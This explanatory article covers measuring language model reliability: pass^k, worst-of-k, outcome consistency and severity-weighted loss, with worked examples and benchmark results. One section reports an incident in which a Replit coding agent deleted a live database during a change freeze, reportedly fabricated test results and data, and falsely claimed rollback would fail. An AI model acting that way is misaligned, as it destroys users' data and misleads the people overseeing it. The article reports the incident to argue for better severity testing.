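# Average Quality and Rare Serious Failures in Language Model Outputs

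## Average quality and the chance of a disqualifying error

Developers and users usually compare large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by an average, either the mean grade their outputs receive or the share of test questions they answer correctly. A model with a high average can still occasionally produce an output so wrong that it is unusable or harmful to use. The rate of such failures is a different quantity from the average, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

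### One prompt, many possible outputs

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. An answer of several hundred tokens therefore takes several hundred draws. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which a model continues the phrase "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". About one run in three therefore continues with "the", and every later token in that run is drawn based on that different beginning.

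Some services let users reduce the randomness. At a "temperature" setting of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which in theory gives the same output every time. Commercial services still return varying outputs at that setting, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and the number of other requests the server is handling at the same time.

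A prompt has a range of possible outputs, and each output is a single draw from that range. A prompt that has produced good outputs five times may still fail on the sixth. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts from this premise.

Some terms make this easier to discuss. An *item* is one task or question given to a model, together with the output it returns. *Average quality* is the mean score or success rate over many items. A *disqualifying error* is one that makes an output unusable or harmful however good the rest of it is: a twelve-page legal brief that cites a case which does not exist, or a translated leaflet that drops the word "not" from a warning. The *per-item failure probability* is the chance that one attempt at a particular item contains such an error. The *failure rate* is that probability averaged over a stated set of items:

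failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here pᵢ is the failure probability of item i, and wᵢ is that item's share of all use. Software engineers have long used a sum of this form. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the version for conventional programs, in which each p is either 0 or 1 because the same input in the same state always has the same result. With a sampled model, p can be any value from 0 to 1.

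The weights, which engineers call the operational profile, matter as much as the probabilities. Suppose a model fails on one email in 1,000 and one tax question in 20. Someone whose requests are 99 percent emails and the rest tax questions will see a failure about once in 670 requests. An accountant who splits requests evenly between the two will see one about every 39. The definition specifies "a stated set of items" because the same model's failure rate depends on the mix of requests.

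A long list of known mistakes is weak evidence of how often a model fails, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused trouble, on average, about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred of those faults would lower the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would lower it by 0.2. A collection of absurd chatbot answers is also weak evidence, because it doesn't include a count of the ordinary requests that went well.

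*Reliability* is a broader term for how dependably a model avoids disqualifying errors across attempts, wordings and items. It concerns ordinary use, in which people ask for what they want in their own words and nobody is trying to make the model fail. Zhao separates reliability from security on this ground, and Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their measurements. Excluding attacks also makes mathematical sense, because an attacker looks for the items with the highest failure probability and sends only those, so weights taken from normal use no longer describe what the model will face. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), addressed to a US government standards centre, argues that AI agents (models that act through tools, for instance by editing files or issuing refunds)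 already endanger the systems they work on even without an adversary.

### When the higher average is the worse choice

Suppose graders score outputs from 0 to 10 and give a 0 to any output with a disqualifying error. Model A scores 8 every time. Model B scores 9 on 97 outputs in 100 and 0 on the other three. B's mean is 0.97 × 9 + 0.03 × 0 = 8.73, and A's is 8.00. B therefore ranks first by mean score, and it also wins 97 in 100 side-by-side comparisons of single outputs.

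That ranking assumes that a zero is merely worthless. Over a hundred outputs, B scores one point higher than A 97 times and eight points lower three times, so it finishes 73 points ahead. But if a zero also does damage equal to D points on the same scale, B's mean becomes 8.73 − 0.03D, which drops below 8 once D passes about 24. B is therefore the worse model once the damage from one failure exceeds the value of about three of A's outputs. A wrong bank account number on one invoice probably does that much damage.

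The difference between A and B is clearer over repeated use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. With a failure rate f and n independent tasks, that probability is (1 − f)ⁿ. For B it falls below one half at 23 tasks and to about 5 percent at 100, while for A it stays at 100 percent. The formula does not hold when an agent carries its memory and files from one task to the next, because an early error can spoil later work and the tasks are no longer independent.

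Which model to prefer depends on how people use the outputs. Someone looking for a product name might ask for twenty suggestions, read them all and keep one. Only the best suggestion matters, and skipping a zero takes a second. B's best score is 9, and the chance that any two given suggestions are both zeros is about one in 1,100. Variety also helps here. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of their research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a creative writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be terrible at its job.

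Suppose a nurse asks for a child's drug dose by body weight. A score of 9 means the right dose with a clear explanation, an 8 means the right dose with a clumsy one, and a 0 means a dose ten times too high. B's 97 clear explanations don't help the three children who get the wrong dose. A is therefore much better than B here, and would be even if B's good answers were all tens.

Failures do less harm when a person reviews each output before acting on it, because a failure that the reviewer catches only wastes time. Rabanser and colleagues therefore distinguish *augmentation*, in which a human approves the output, from *automation*, in which the output is the final action. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. How much human review reduces the risk depends on how likely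 the reviewer is to notice the error.

Model A is an idealisation, since nobody has shown that a general-purpose model has a failure probability of exactly zero, but the difference in shape between A and B does appear in real data. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models on 58 word puzzles, scoring each attempt by F1, which combines the share of valid words a model found with the share of its words that were valid. The proprietary models scored near the maximum and never scored zero on any puzzle. The open Qwen models mixed moderate successes with complete failures, in which they produced no valid words. The study shows that a middling mean can come from a mixture of decent answers and complete failures, with few scores near the mean. It isn't an example of the trade-off between A and B, because the steadier models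 also had higher means.

### Spread, severity and warning

The failure rate fixes one problem with the mean score, which is that good outputs can make up for bad ones. But the failure rate is still an average, and it omits the same three things as the mean.

An overall failure rate doesn't show how the failures are spread over items. Model B's three failures in 100 could come from a model with a 3 percent chance of failing on every item, or from one that always fails on the same three items and always succeeds on the other 97. A user who spots an error and tries again will get a good answer 97 times in 100 in the first case and never in the second. But an organisation can find and label a fixed set of bad items and send them to a person instead. Rabanser and colleagues consider an agent with 60 percent accuracy far more manageable if it fails on the same tasks every time than if it succeeds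 60 percent of the time on every task. Telling the two patterns apart requires repeated runs through a test set, which is the purpose of measures such as pass^k, the share of items solved in all k attempts.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on large families of similar inputs and found that most failures came from a small subset of those inputs. It also found that some models with indistinguishable accuracy on standard benchmarks had substantially different estimated failure rates. For such models, benchmark accuracy no longer indicates how often they fail, at least on the tasks the benchmarks cover.

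Failures also differ in *severity*, the harm a failure does if somebody uses the output. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary file-management agents, each 80 percent accurate. When the first one fails, it misnames a folder or puts a document in the wrong place, and someone spends a few seconds fixing it. The second has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive, and once overwrote a configuration file that took engineers hours to reconstruct. Their accuracy scores don't reflect this difference. The researchers also keep their safety score out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent would look fine once its safety score was averaged with the others.

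Finally, average quality doesn't show whether anyone can recognize a failure before it does harm. A plausible wrong answer is harder to spot than an empty page. Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which a customer read in an answer from Air Canada's chatbot that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Nothing in the answer marked it as doubtful. The customer relied on it to buy a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, and the airline refused to pay because its real policy ruled out such refunds. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. If the chatbot had passed questions about refund policy to staff, the same underlying error rate would have done much less damage.

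### Why engineers limit the probability of failure

Aviation and nuclear power faced this problem decades before language models. An average over all flights is of little use to a regulator, because ten thousand smooth flights don't help the passengers on one that crashes. Regulators instead limit how often each kind of failure may occur, with lower limits for worse failures.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aircraft regulator, allows a fault that slightly raises the crew's workload to have a probability of about one in 1,000 per flight hour. For a fault that would normally destroy the aircraft, the limit is about one in a billion. The second figure goes back to British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems,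 which gave a limit of one in ten million for all catastrophic system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each.

The one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. Rabanser and colleagues leave this out when they shorten the limit to one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The FAA also doesn't treat the limit as an accident-rate goal or accept it as sufficient by itself. Designers must also show that no single failure can lead to catastrophe.

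Nuclear regulators reason in a similar way. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, records two benchmarks: damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years. An earlier proposal, from the Commission's advisory committee in 1980, departed from averages more openly by giving a rare accident that kills many people at once more weight than many small accidents that kill the same number in total.

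Engineers count failures per demand for equipment that acts only when called upon, such as an emergency shutdown system. This is the closest counterpart to failures per item. The band for the SIL 4 grade runs from one failure in 10,000 demands to one in 100,000, according to Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*. (Rabanser and colleagues list it as below one in 100,000, which is the band's lower limit.) Model B fails on three items in 100, which is 300 times the highest rate SIL 4 allows.

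Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to language models. The classical definition of reliability needs a clear notion of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that AI agents currently lack all three, because an agent may encounter any web page or instruction and may reach the right result by an unsafe route. They therefore measure observable behaviour, such as whether repeated runs agree, and leave the formal definition for later. Zhao would keep the classical definition and accept much harder modelling, provided that each claim states whose use it covers and under what conditions. They disagree mostly about the order of work, since Rabanser and colleagues also want formal definitions eventually, and Zhao offers a research programme, not a finished method. A hospital that uses a model for one narrow question can already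 define failure and count the cases, but the maker of a general chatbot can hardly do this.

One could also doubt that the distinction between accuracy and reliability will last. A model that is always right has no failures whose distribution, severity or predictability could be studied, so enough progress on accuracy would make a separate study of reliability unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but deny that current models are close. For high-stakes autonomous work, they think the distinction stops mattering much only somewhere between 99.9 and 99.999 percent accuracy, and they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before, though they offer this as a hunch. Even at 99.999 percent accuracy, a service that returns a million outputs a day still produces ten failures daily.

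## What repeated attempts reveal

Running a model through a test set several times shows whether it fails on the same items each time. Testers usually summarize the results with one of three numbers.

### Counting successes over several attempts

*Pass@1* is the ordinary success rate, the share of single attempts that succeed. *Pass@k* is the share of items that the model solves at least once in k attempts. *Pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k") is the share that it solves in all k attempts. All three are equal when k is 1.

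The formula for pass^k comes from the success probabilities of the separate items. Let sᵢ be the chance that one attempt at item i succeeds. If attempts are independent, two of them both succeed with probability sᵢ × sᵢ, and k of them all succeed with probability sᵢᵏ. Pass^k is the mean of that quantity over the n items in the test:

pass^k = (s₁ᵏ + s₂ᵏ + … + sₙᵏ) / n

All k attempts at item i fail with probability (1 − sᵢ)ᵏ, so pass@k is one minus the mean of this probability across items. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes such a test as two levels of sampling, in which the tester draws a task from a population and then an attempt at that task. Extra attempts improve the estimate of sᵢ for tasks already in the test, but they add no information about tasks outside it.

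Testers have to estimate sᵢᵏ from a limited number of runs, and raising the observed success rate to the power k gives estimates that are too high on average. Suppose a model solves an item in four runs out of five. For k = 2, squaring the observed rate of 0.8 gives 0.64. But only six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the unbiased estimate is 0.6. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) give the general rule, which is to divide the number of ways to choose k successful runs by the number of ways to choose any k runs.

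The choice of method can noticeably change a published figure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which covers 507 business tasks with 20 runs each, uses the simpler method and reports a pass^20 of 11.75 percent for GPT-5.2. The unbiased method gives 8.7 percent, because GPT-5.2 solved only 44 of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs. The results differ because a task solved in 19 of 20 runs counts as 0.36 of a task under the simpler method and as zero under the unbiased one.

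Pass@k suits tasks where the user has a way to identify a good attempt. Researchers first used it for code generation, where small test programs check each attempt, so a developer can generate ten versions and keep one that works. Ten answers to a legal question are less useful to someone who doesn't know enough law to tell which are good.

### Two models that succeed 90 percent of the time

Suppose Model C succeeds 90 percent of the time on every item, while Model D always succeeds on nine items in ten and never on the tenth. Both have a pass@1 of 90 percent. C's pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. D's is (9 × 1⁸ + 1 × 0⁸) / 10, or 90 percent, and it would be the same for any number of attempts. C scores higher on pass@8 because it solves practically every item at least once in eight attempts, while D still solves only 90 percent.

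Any model with the same average success rate as C and D has a pass^k within the range they set. If that average is a, pass^k is lowest, at aᵏ, when all items are equally hard for the model, and highest, at a, when the model always succeeds on some items and always fails on the rest. Between those limits, pass^k depends on how concentrated the model's failures are on particular items.

Pass^8 measures whether eight attempts at the same item all succeed. If a user instead sends eight items picked at random, D has the same 43 percent chance as C of succeeding on all of them, because each pick has a one-in-ten chance of being a bad item. D's advantage appears only when the same requests recur or when somebody knows which items are bad.

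That knowledge makes D much easier to work with. Staff can take over the bad items, and a developer can reproduce the failures at will, change the instructions and see at once whether the change worked. With C, removing the items that failed in testing doesn't help, because the remaining items still fail 10 percent of the time. If a failed item succeeds after a developer changes something, the success is most likely due to chance.

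C's one advantage is that a retry usually works, which raises its success rate to 99 percent if a checker can recognize errors. D's advantage also depends on recognizing a bad item when it arrives, so a list of failed test questions is little help unless someone can identify what they have in common.

### Pass^k in customer service

Yao and colleagues at Sierra introduced pass^k in 2024 for agents that deal with customers. Their benchmark, τ-bench, has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent can't see. The agent uses software tools to look up and change records, and it has to follow a written policy. At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. The shop allows only one exchange per order. In one failed run, GPT-4o exchanged one item immediately, so it could no longer exchange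 the other item the customer wanted to swap.

GPT-4o was the best model tested, with a pass@1 of about 61 percent on the shop tasks and 35 percent on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was just under 25 percent. If all the shop tasks had been equally hard for GPT-4o, its pass^8 would have been about 2 percent. GPT-4o therefore solved a fair number of tasks reliably, but many of its successes were on tasks it also sometimes failed.

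The agent ran at temperature zero and the simulated customer at temperature one, so much of the variation probably came from the customer phrasing the same request differently. Pass^k on τ-bench therefore combines inconsistency on identical inputs with inconsistency across different wordings, both of which a real service desk would encounter.

Yao and colleagues also used repeated runs to find mistakes in their own tasks. They ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the ones with little or no success, because the results alone don't show whether the model can't do a task or the answer key is wrong. Their checks missed some mistakes, and Rabanser and colleagues report that later researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

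### The worst of several answers

Pass^k needs a clear line between success and failure, which medical advice often lacks. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, instead scores answers against criteria written by physicians. It has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians helped develop it, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Its worst-of-k score is the expected lowest score among k answers to the same question, averaged over questions. If every score were either 0 or 1, the lowest of k scores would be 1 only when all k answers succeeded, so worst-of-k would equal pass^k.

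Worst-of-k can reverse a ranking by mean score. The previous section compared Model A, which scores 8 every time, with Model B, which scores 9 on 97 outputs in 100 and 0 on the rest. B has the higher mean, but if its zeros fall at random, its expected worst-of-16 score is 9 × 0.97¹⁶, or about 5.5, while A's is still 8. B's expected score is lower than A's whenever k is 4 or more.

OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.60 on HealthBench, nearly twice GPT-4o's 0.32, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. When testers asked a model the same question 16 times, the worst score could be a third below the average, TechRound reports. At that rate, a model with o3's average would score about 0.40 on its worst answer.

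An answer that scores 0.40 isn't necessarily dangerous. It might have omitted useful background, or it might have told someone with chest pain to wait until Monday to see a doctor. Worst-of-k scores also fall as k grows, and random grading errors lower them further, so two worst-of-k scores are comparable only if k and the grading method are the same.

*A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* applied the same measure to 60 clinical cases with ten answers each. By k = 10, the score of MedGPT, a specialized medical model, had fallen by about a third, and the scores of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B had fallen by two thirds. Claude 3.7's score was below 0.1. These are all older models, but their results varied widely, and the mean scores alone would not have shown how far each model's score could fall.

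### How failures are spread in practice

Real models mostly fall between C and D. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, rates them by *time horizon*, the task length at which it predicts a given success rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. That figure could mean that GPT-5 had an even chance on every task of about that length, or that it always succeeded on half of them and always failed on the other half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a result between these two extremes. On tasks that take an expert from 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

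METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had had an even chance of success on every task, it would have had mixed results on about 97 percent of them, so most of its failures came from differences between tasks. Passing all six runs doesn't show that a model always succeeds at a task, though, because a model with a true success rate of 90 percent will pass all six about half the time.

A model's overall score can stay steady across runs even when its results on individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a coding agent based on GLM-5.1, a mid-range model. The standard deviation of the overall quality score between runs was only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Of the 32 scenarios, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. In each run, the new failures roughly offset the new successes.

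*cua-speedrun* (2026) found the opposite for GPT-6 Astra on 50 computer-use tasks. Over five runs, Astra fully solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times each, and six tasks never. This is close to Model D, and an engineer could list the six tasks Astra never fully solved.

*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gives pass^k for eleven models over eight runs of a set of auditing tasks. Five of them show how far models can drift apart as k grows:

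| Model | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 60% | 50% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 29% | 18% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 17% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are practically tied on a single attempt, but Gemini solved 18 percent of the tasks in all eight runs, while Kimi solved none of the tasks every time. An accounting firm could give Gemini those tasks, after confirming them with more runs, but it has no comparable set for Kimi. The gap between the two Claude models grows from three points on a single attempt to thirteen points for tasks solved in all eight runs.

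On the business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Kimi K3 solved 94 percent at least once in 20 runs but had a pass^20 of about 18 percent. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by pass@1, with 58 percent, and second by pass^20, with 47 percent. A company choosing by pass@1 would have ranked Astra below three models that were less dependable over 20 runs. Coding agents also vary a good deal between attempts. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), models solved two to three times as many tasks at least once in three attempts as they solved all three times.

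### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues studied whether reliability has improved as models have become more capable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Each question has a short answer that a program can check. The second is the airline part of τ-bench, which they cut to the 26 tasks without known errors. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

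They also rephrased the instructions, made some tools fail, changed the format of the data and asked each model how confident it was. They used the results to compute twelve measures, grouped under consistency, robustness (whether performance holds up when conditions change), predictability (whether stated confidence matches results) and safety.

The measure closest to pass^k is *outcome consistency*:

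outcome consistency = mean of (2sᵢ − 1)² over all items

An item that always succeeds contributes (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1, an item that always fails contributes (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1, and an item that succeeds half the time contributes (2 × 0.5 − 1)² = 0. Model C succeeds 90 percent of the time on every item, so its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. Model D always succeeds on nine items and always fails on the tenth, so its outcome consistency is 1.

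With only five runs per item, the measured value tends to be higher than the true one. Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04, so even an item the model gets right half the time always contributes more than 0. Model C's measured value would be about 0.71 on average.

Expanding the square shows that outcome consistency equals 1 − 4 × (pass^1 − pass^2), so it depends only on how much the success rate drops when a model must succeed on two attempts instead of one. For the auditing results above, this gives about 0.40 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.76 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Astra succeeds far more often on a single attempt. Gemini's figure is high largely because it consistently fails most of the tasks. *SEATauBench* (2026) instead divides pass^k by pass@1, a ratio that isn't affected by tasks the model always fails. For k = 8, this ratio is 0.48 for Model C and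 1 for Model D.

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while their overall reliability score rose only a little. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. They suggest that the fixed set of tools in τ-bench may make steady behaviour easier than GAIA's open-ended web searches do, though they don't rule out other causes.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task and takes a different one each time. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. On GAIA, the amount of computation they used on the same question also varied a great deal. Rabanser and colleagues reported outcome consistency of 30 to 75 percent in their plain-language account of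 an earlier draft. Readers later found a mistake in the calculation as that draft stated it, so it is best not to rely on that range.

The researchers acknowledge that the overall reliability score is a design choice. It is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and outcome consistency makes up only a third of the consistency part. Raising outcome consistency from Model C's 0.64 to Model D's perfect 1 would therefore add just 0.04 to the overall score. Two of the three robustness measures were already near their maximum for most models, so robustness had little room to improve. An agent that reaches the right result every time by different routes also loses points, even though many users wouldn't care. Weighting the parts differently could produce a steeper or flatter trend from the same runs. However, the researchers fixed their list of measures before running the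 experiments, so they couldn't have picked the ones that showed the slowest progress.

The τ-bench results cover 26 tasks, so each task is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy, and small differences between models mean little. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy for all the models but didn't reliably raise consistency. That makes sense, because a model that fails a task every time due to a wrong answer key counts as perfectly consistent on that task.

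The researchers also ran each benchmark with only one *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step. Other scaffolds might give different results. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) compared two scaffolds with plain single-pass generation on 17 engineering problems. One of them, SimpleAgent, raised the chance of solving a problem at least once in three attempts for all six models, but did not always make them more consistent. The Princeton study also ran its models at temperature zero, which may have made them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

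### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

One objection to studying reliability separately is that high enough accuracy makes it unnecessary. This can be made precise for outcome consistency, which can't be lower than (2a − 1)² when the average success rate, a, is at least one half. At 60 percent accuracy that minimum is only 0.04, so a user can infer almost nothing about consistency from accuracy. At 90 percent the minimum is 0.64. At 99 percent it is 0.96, so measuring consistency separately would add very little.

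Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection only for a perfect model, and they draw a comparison with fairness. A classifier that is always right is also fair to every group, but people still measure fairness because real classifiers make mistakes. They call the objection "practically vacuous" today and think it will probably remain so, because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two models with equal accuracy can still differ as much as C and D do.

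The point about harder benchmarks is the weaker part of this reply. A company that uses a model to sort invoices doesn't get harder invoices each year. On a fixed job like that, accuracy may eventually rise so high that consistency needs no separate work, even while researchers struggle with new benchmarks. The reply is much stronger for work that models can barely do.

Some recent results suggest that more capable models are more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, three times on cases in which an agent has to find the cause of a software fault. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved in some runs and not others was 32 to 36 percent with Luna and 7 or 8 percent with Sol. Most of the improvement therefore came from cases that Luna already solved in some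 runs. With Luna, one agent's score ranged from 62 to 76 percent across runs, so a comparison based on a single run could have ranked the agents incorrectly.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) shows a similar pattern for 19 models on 467 tasks that involve long chains of requests to other software. Given five attempts, the weakest model solved 85 percent of the tasks at least once, and the best solved 92 percent. The share solved in all five attempts (pass^5) ranged from 42 to 86 percent. For the strongest models, this share was 1.8 to 3.8 points below the success rate on a single attempt (pass^1), while for the small GPT-5.4-mini it was 26.3 points below. On these tasks, the strong models differed from the weak ones mainly in how consistently they succeeded.

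These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that consistency has stalled everywhere, and some of them involve models newer than any that Rabanser and colleagues tested. But the auditing results point the other way. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest accuracy on the audits, yet it still lost 25 points between one attempt and eight. GPT-6 Astra, which gave the same result in every run on 48 of the 50 computer tasks, fell from 44 to 13 percent on the audits. The two tests used different setups, so the tasks alone may not explain the gap. Still, a firm could learn very little about how consistently Astra would perform audits from its consistency on computer tasks.

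## Measuring how bad the failures are

Pass^k and outcome consistency count every failure equally, regardless of severity. To account for severity, evaluators have to judge how much harm each failure would do, then choose a rule for combining those judgements to compare models. The choice of rule can change which model looks better.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, whose service writes and runs code from plain-language requests. Despite a freeze on changes to live systems, the agent deleted the project's live database, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, named after Lemkin's company, adds that the agent reportedly fabricated test results and data.

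A second attempt fixes most bad outputs, but it can't restore a deleted record. The agent also generated a message that a rollback, which restores a database to an earlier state, would not work. That was wrong. Lemkin recovered the data by hand, which was possible only because it still existed somewhere.

The harm therefore depended on the agent's environment as well as on the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes mostly limit the damage a wrong command can do, and don't make the underlying model less likely to issue one. Rabanser and colleagues argue that grading the severity of failures in testing would have exposed the danger before release. This is plausible only if the test gives the agent a realistic database that it is able to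 delete.

### Twenty bookings, weighed four ways

Suppose Models E and F each book the same 20 business trips. A minor error, such as a missing frequent-flyer number, costs $20 of staff time. A moderate error, such as a flight on the wrong day, costs $80 to change. A severe error, a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city, costs $200. Model E makes five minor errors and two moderate ones, while Model F makes one minor error and one severe one. No booking has more than one error.

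| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings with an error | 7 | 2 |
| Minor / moderate / severe | 5 / 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| Expected loss per booking | $13 | $11 |
| Mean loss in the worst 10 percent | $80 | $110 |
| Bookings that fail under a veto on severe errors | 0 | 1 |

Model F makes fewer errors and has the lower expected loss, but Model E does better on the worst 10 percent of bookings and under the veto.

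*Severity grades* sort failures into levels, with a count for each. They keep the most information and don't require numerical weights, but they often don't produce a ranking. Here F has fewer minor and moderate errors, E has fewer severe ones, and the reader has to decide which matters more.

*Expected loss* multiplies the probability of each kind of error by its cost and adds up the results:

expected loss = p(minor) × $20 + p(moderate) × $80 + p(severe) × $200

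The expected loss per booking is 0.25 × 20 + 0.10 × 80 = $13 for E and 0.05 × 20 + 0.05 × 200 = $11 for F. This is the right measure for a firm that books thousands of trips and can absorb any single loss, because the firm pays the sum of the losses. Choosing F would save it about $2,000 per thousand bookings. But the result depends on the prices, and E would have the lower expected loss if the ticket to the wrong city cost more than $240. Prices are much harder to find for a missed diagnosis than for a plane ticket.

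Expected loss is also a poor guide when a single loss can prevent all later gains. A start-up that permanently loses its only customer database may go out of business before it can benefit from the next thousand good outputs.

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, averages only the worst outcomes. To compute it at 10 percent, a tester sorts the losses from largest to smallest and takes the mean of the top tenth, which is two bookings out of 20. E's two worst bookings cost $80 each, so its CVaR is $80. F's cost $200 and $20, which gives a CVaR of $110. Bank regulators use the same measure for trading losses and call it expected shortfall. The worst-of-k scores in the previous section keep falling as k grows, whereas CVaR at a fixed percentage approaches a stable value as the test gets longer.

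The choice of percentage can change which model does better. At 25 percent, which covers the worst five bookings, both models have a mean loss of $44. At 100 percent, CVaR is the expected loss, so F again does better. There is no formula for the right percentage, and a tester should choose it before seeing the results.

A *veto rule* fails any item that contains a severe error, however good the rest of it is. The term "disqualifying error" implies such a rule. Evaluators don't have to put a price on each error, only separate severe errors from the rest, but the rule ignores all errors that aren't severe. All 20 of Model E's bookings would pass even if each had a moderate error, at a total cost of $1,600. A veto therefore works better as a filter before another measure than as the only measure.

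Some testers let one weakness limit a whole system's rating. *AgentStripes* (2026) rates AI agents on 40 capabilities and treats nine of them as gates, so a weakness in one of the nine can hold an agent below the level its score would earn. Severity labels affect a rating only if the scoring rule uses them. Under an earlier version of the *AgentStripes* scoring method, an agent could lack certain high-severity controls, such as a limit on its permissions, without losing any points.

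Twenty bookings are too few to apply CVaR or a veto with any confidence, because both depend on the rarest events. One severe error in 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.1 and 25 percent. If F's bad ticket had not been in the sample, F would have led or tied on every measure.

### Severity ratings for professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) added severity ratings to a large comparison of models with human professionals. The OpenAI researchers collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The work products include legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans (OpenAI, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, 2025). A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

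For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model produced three outputs per task, and three graders judged each output. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6 percent of comparisons. GPT-5 won or tied about 39 percent and lost about 61 percent.

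A loss could mean anything from a plainer slide deck to a dangerous care plan, so further experts rated GPT-5's losing outputs. "Catastrophic" meant harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. "Bad" meant unfit for use but not dangerous, and "acceptable but subpar" meant usable but weaker than the human's work. The experts could also overrule the original grader and prefer the model's output.

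About 29 percent of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, including about 3 percent that were catastrophic. In another 23 percent, the expert preferred the model's output. The remaining ratings, roughly 48 percent, were acceptable but subpar, so about half of GPT-5's losing outputs were usable.

Multiplying by the loss rate gives an estimate for all of GPT-5's outputs:

bad or catastrophic: 0.61 × 0.29 ≈ 18 percent

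catastrophic: 0.61 × 0.03 ≈ 1.8 percent

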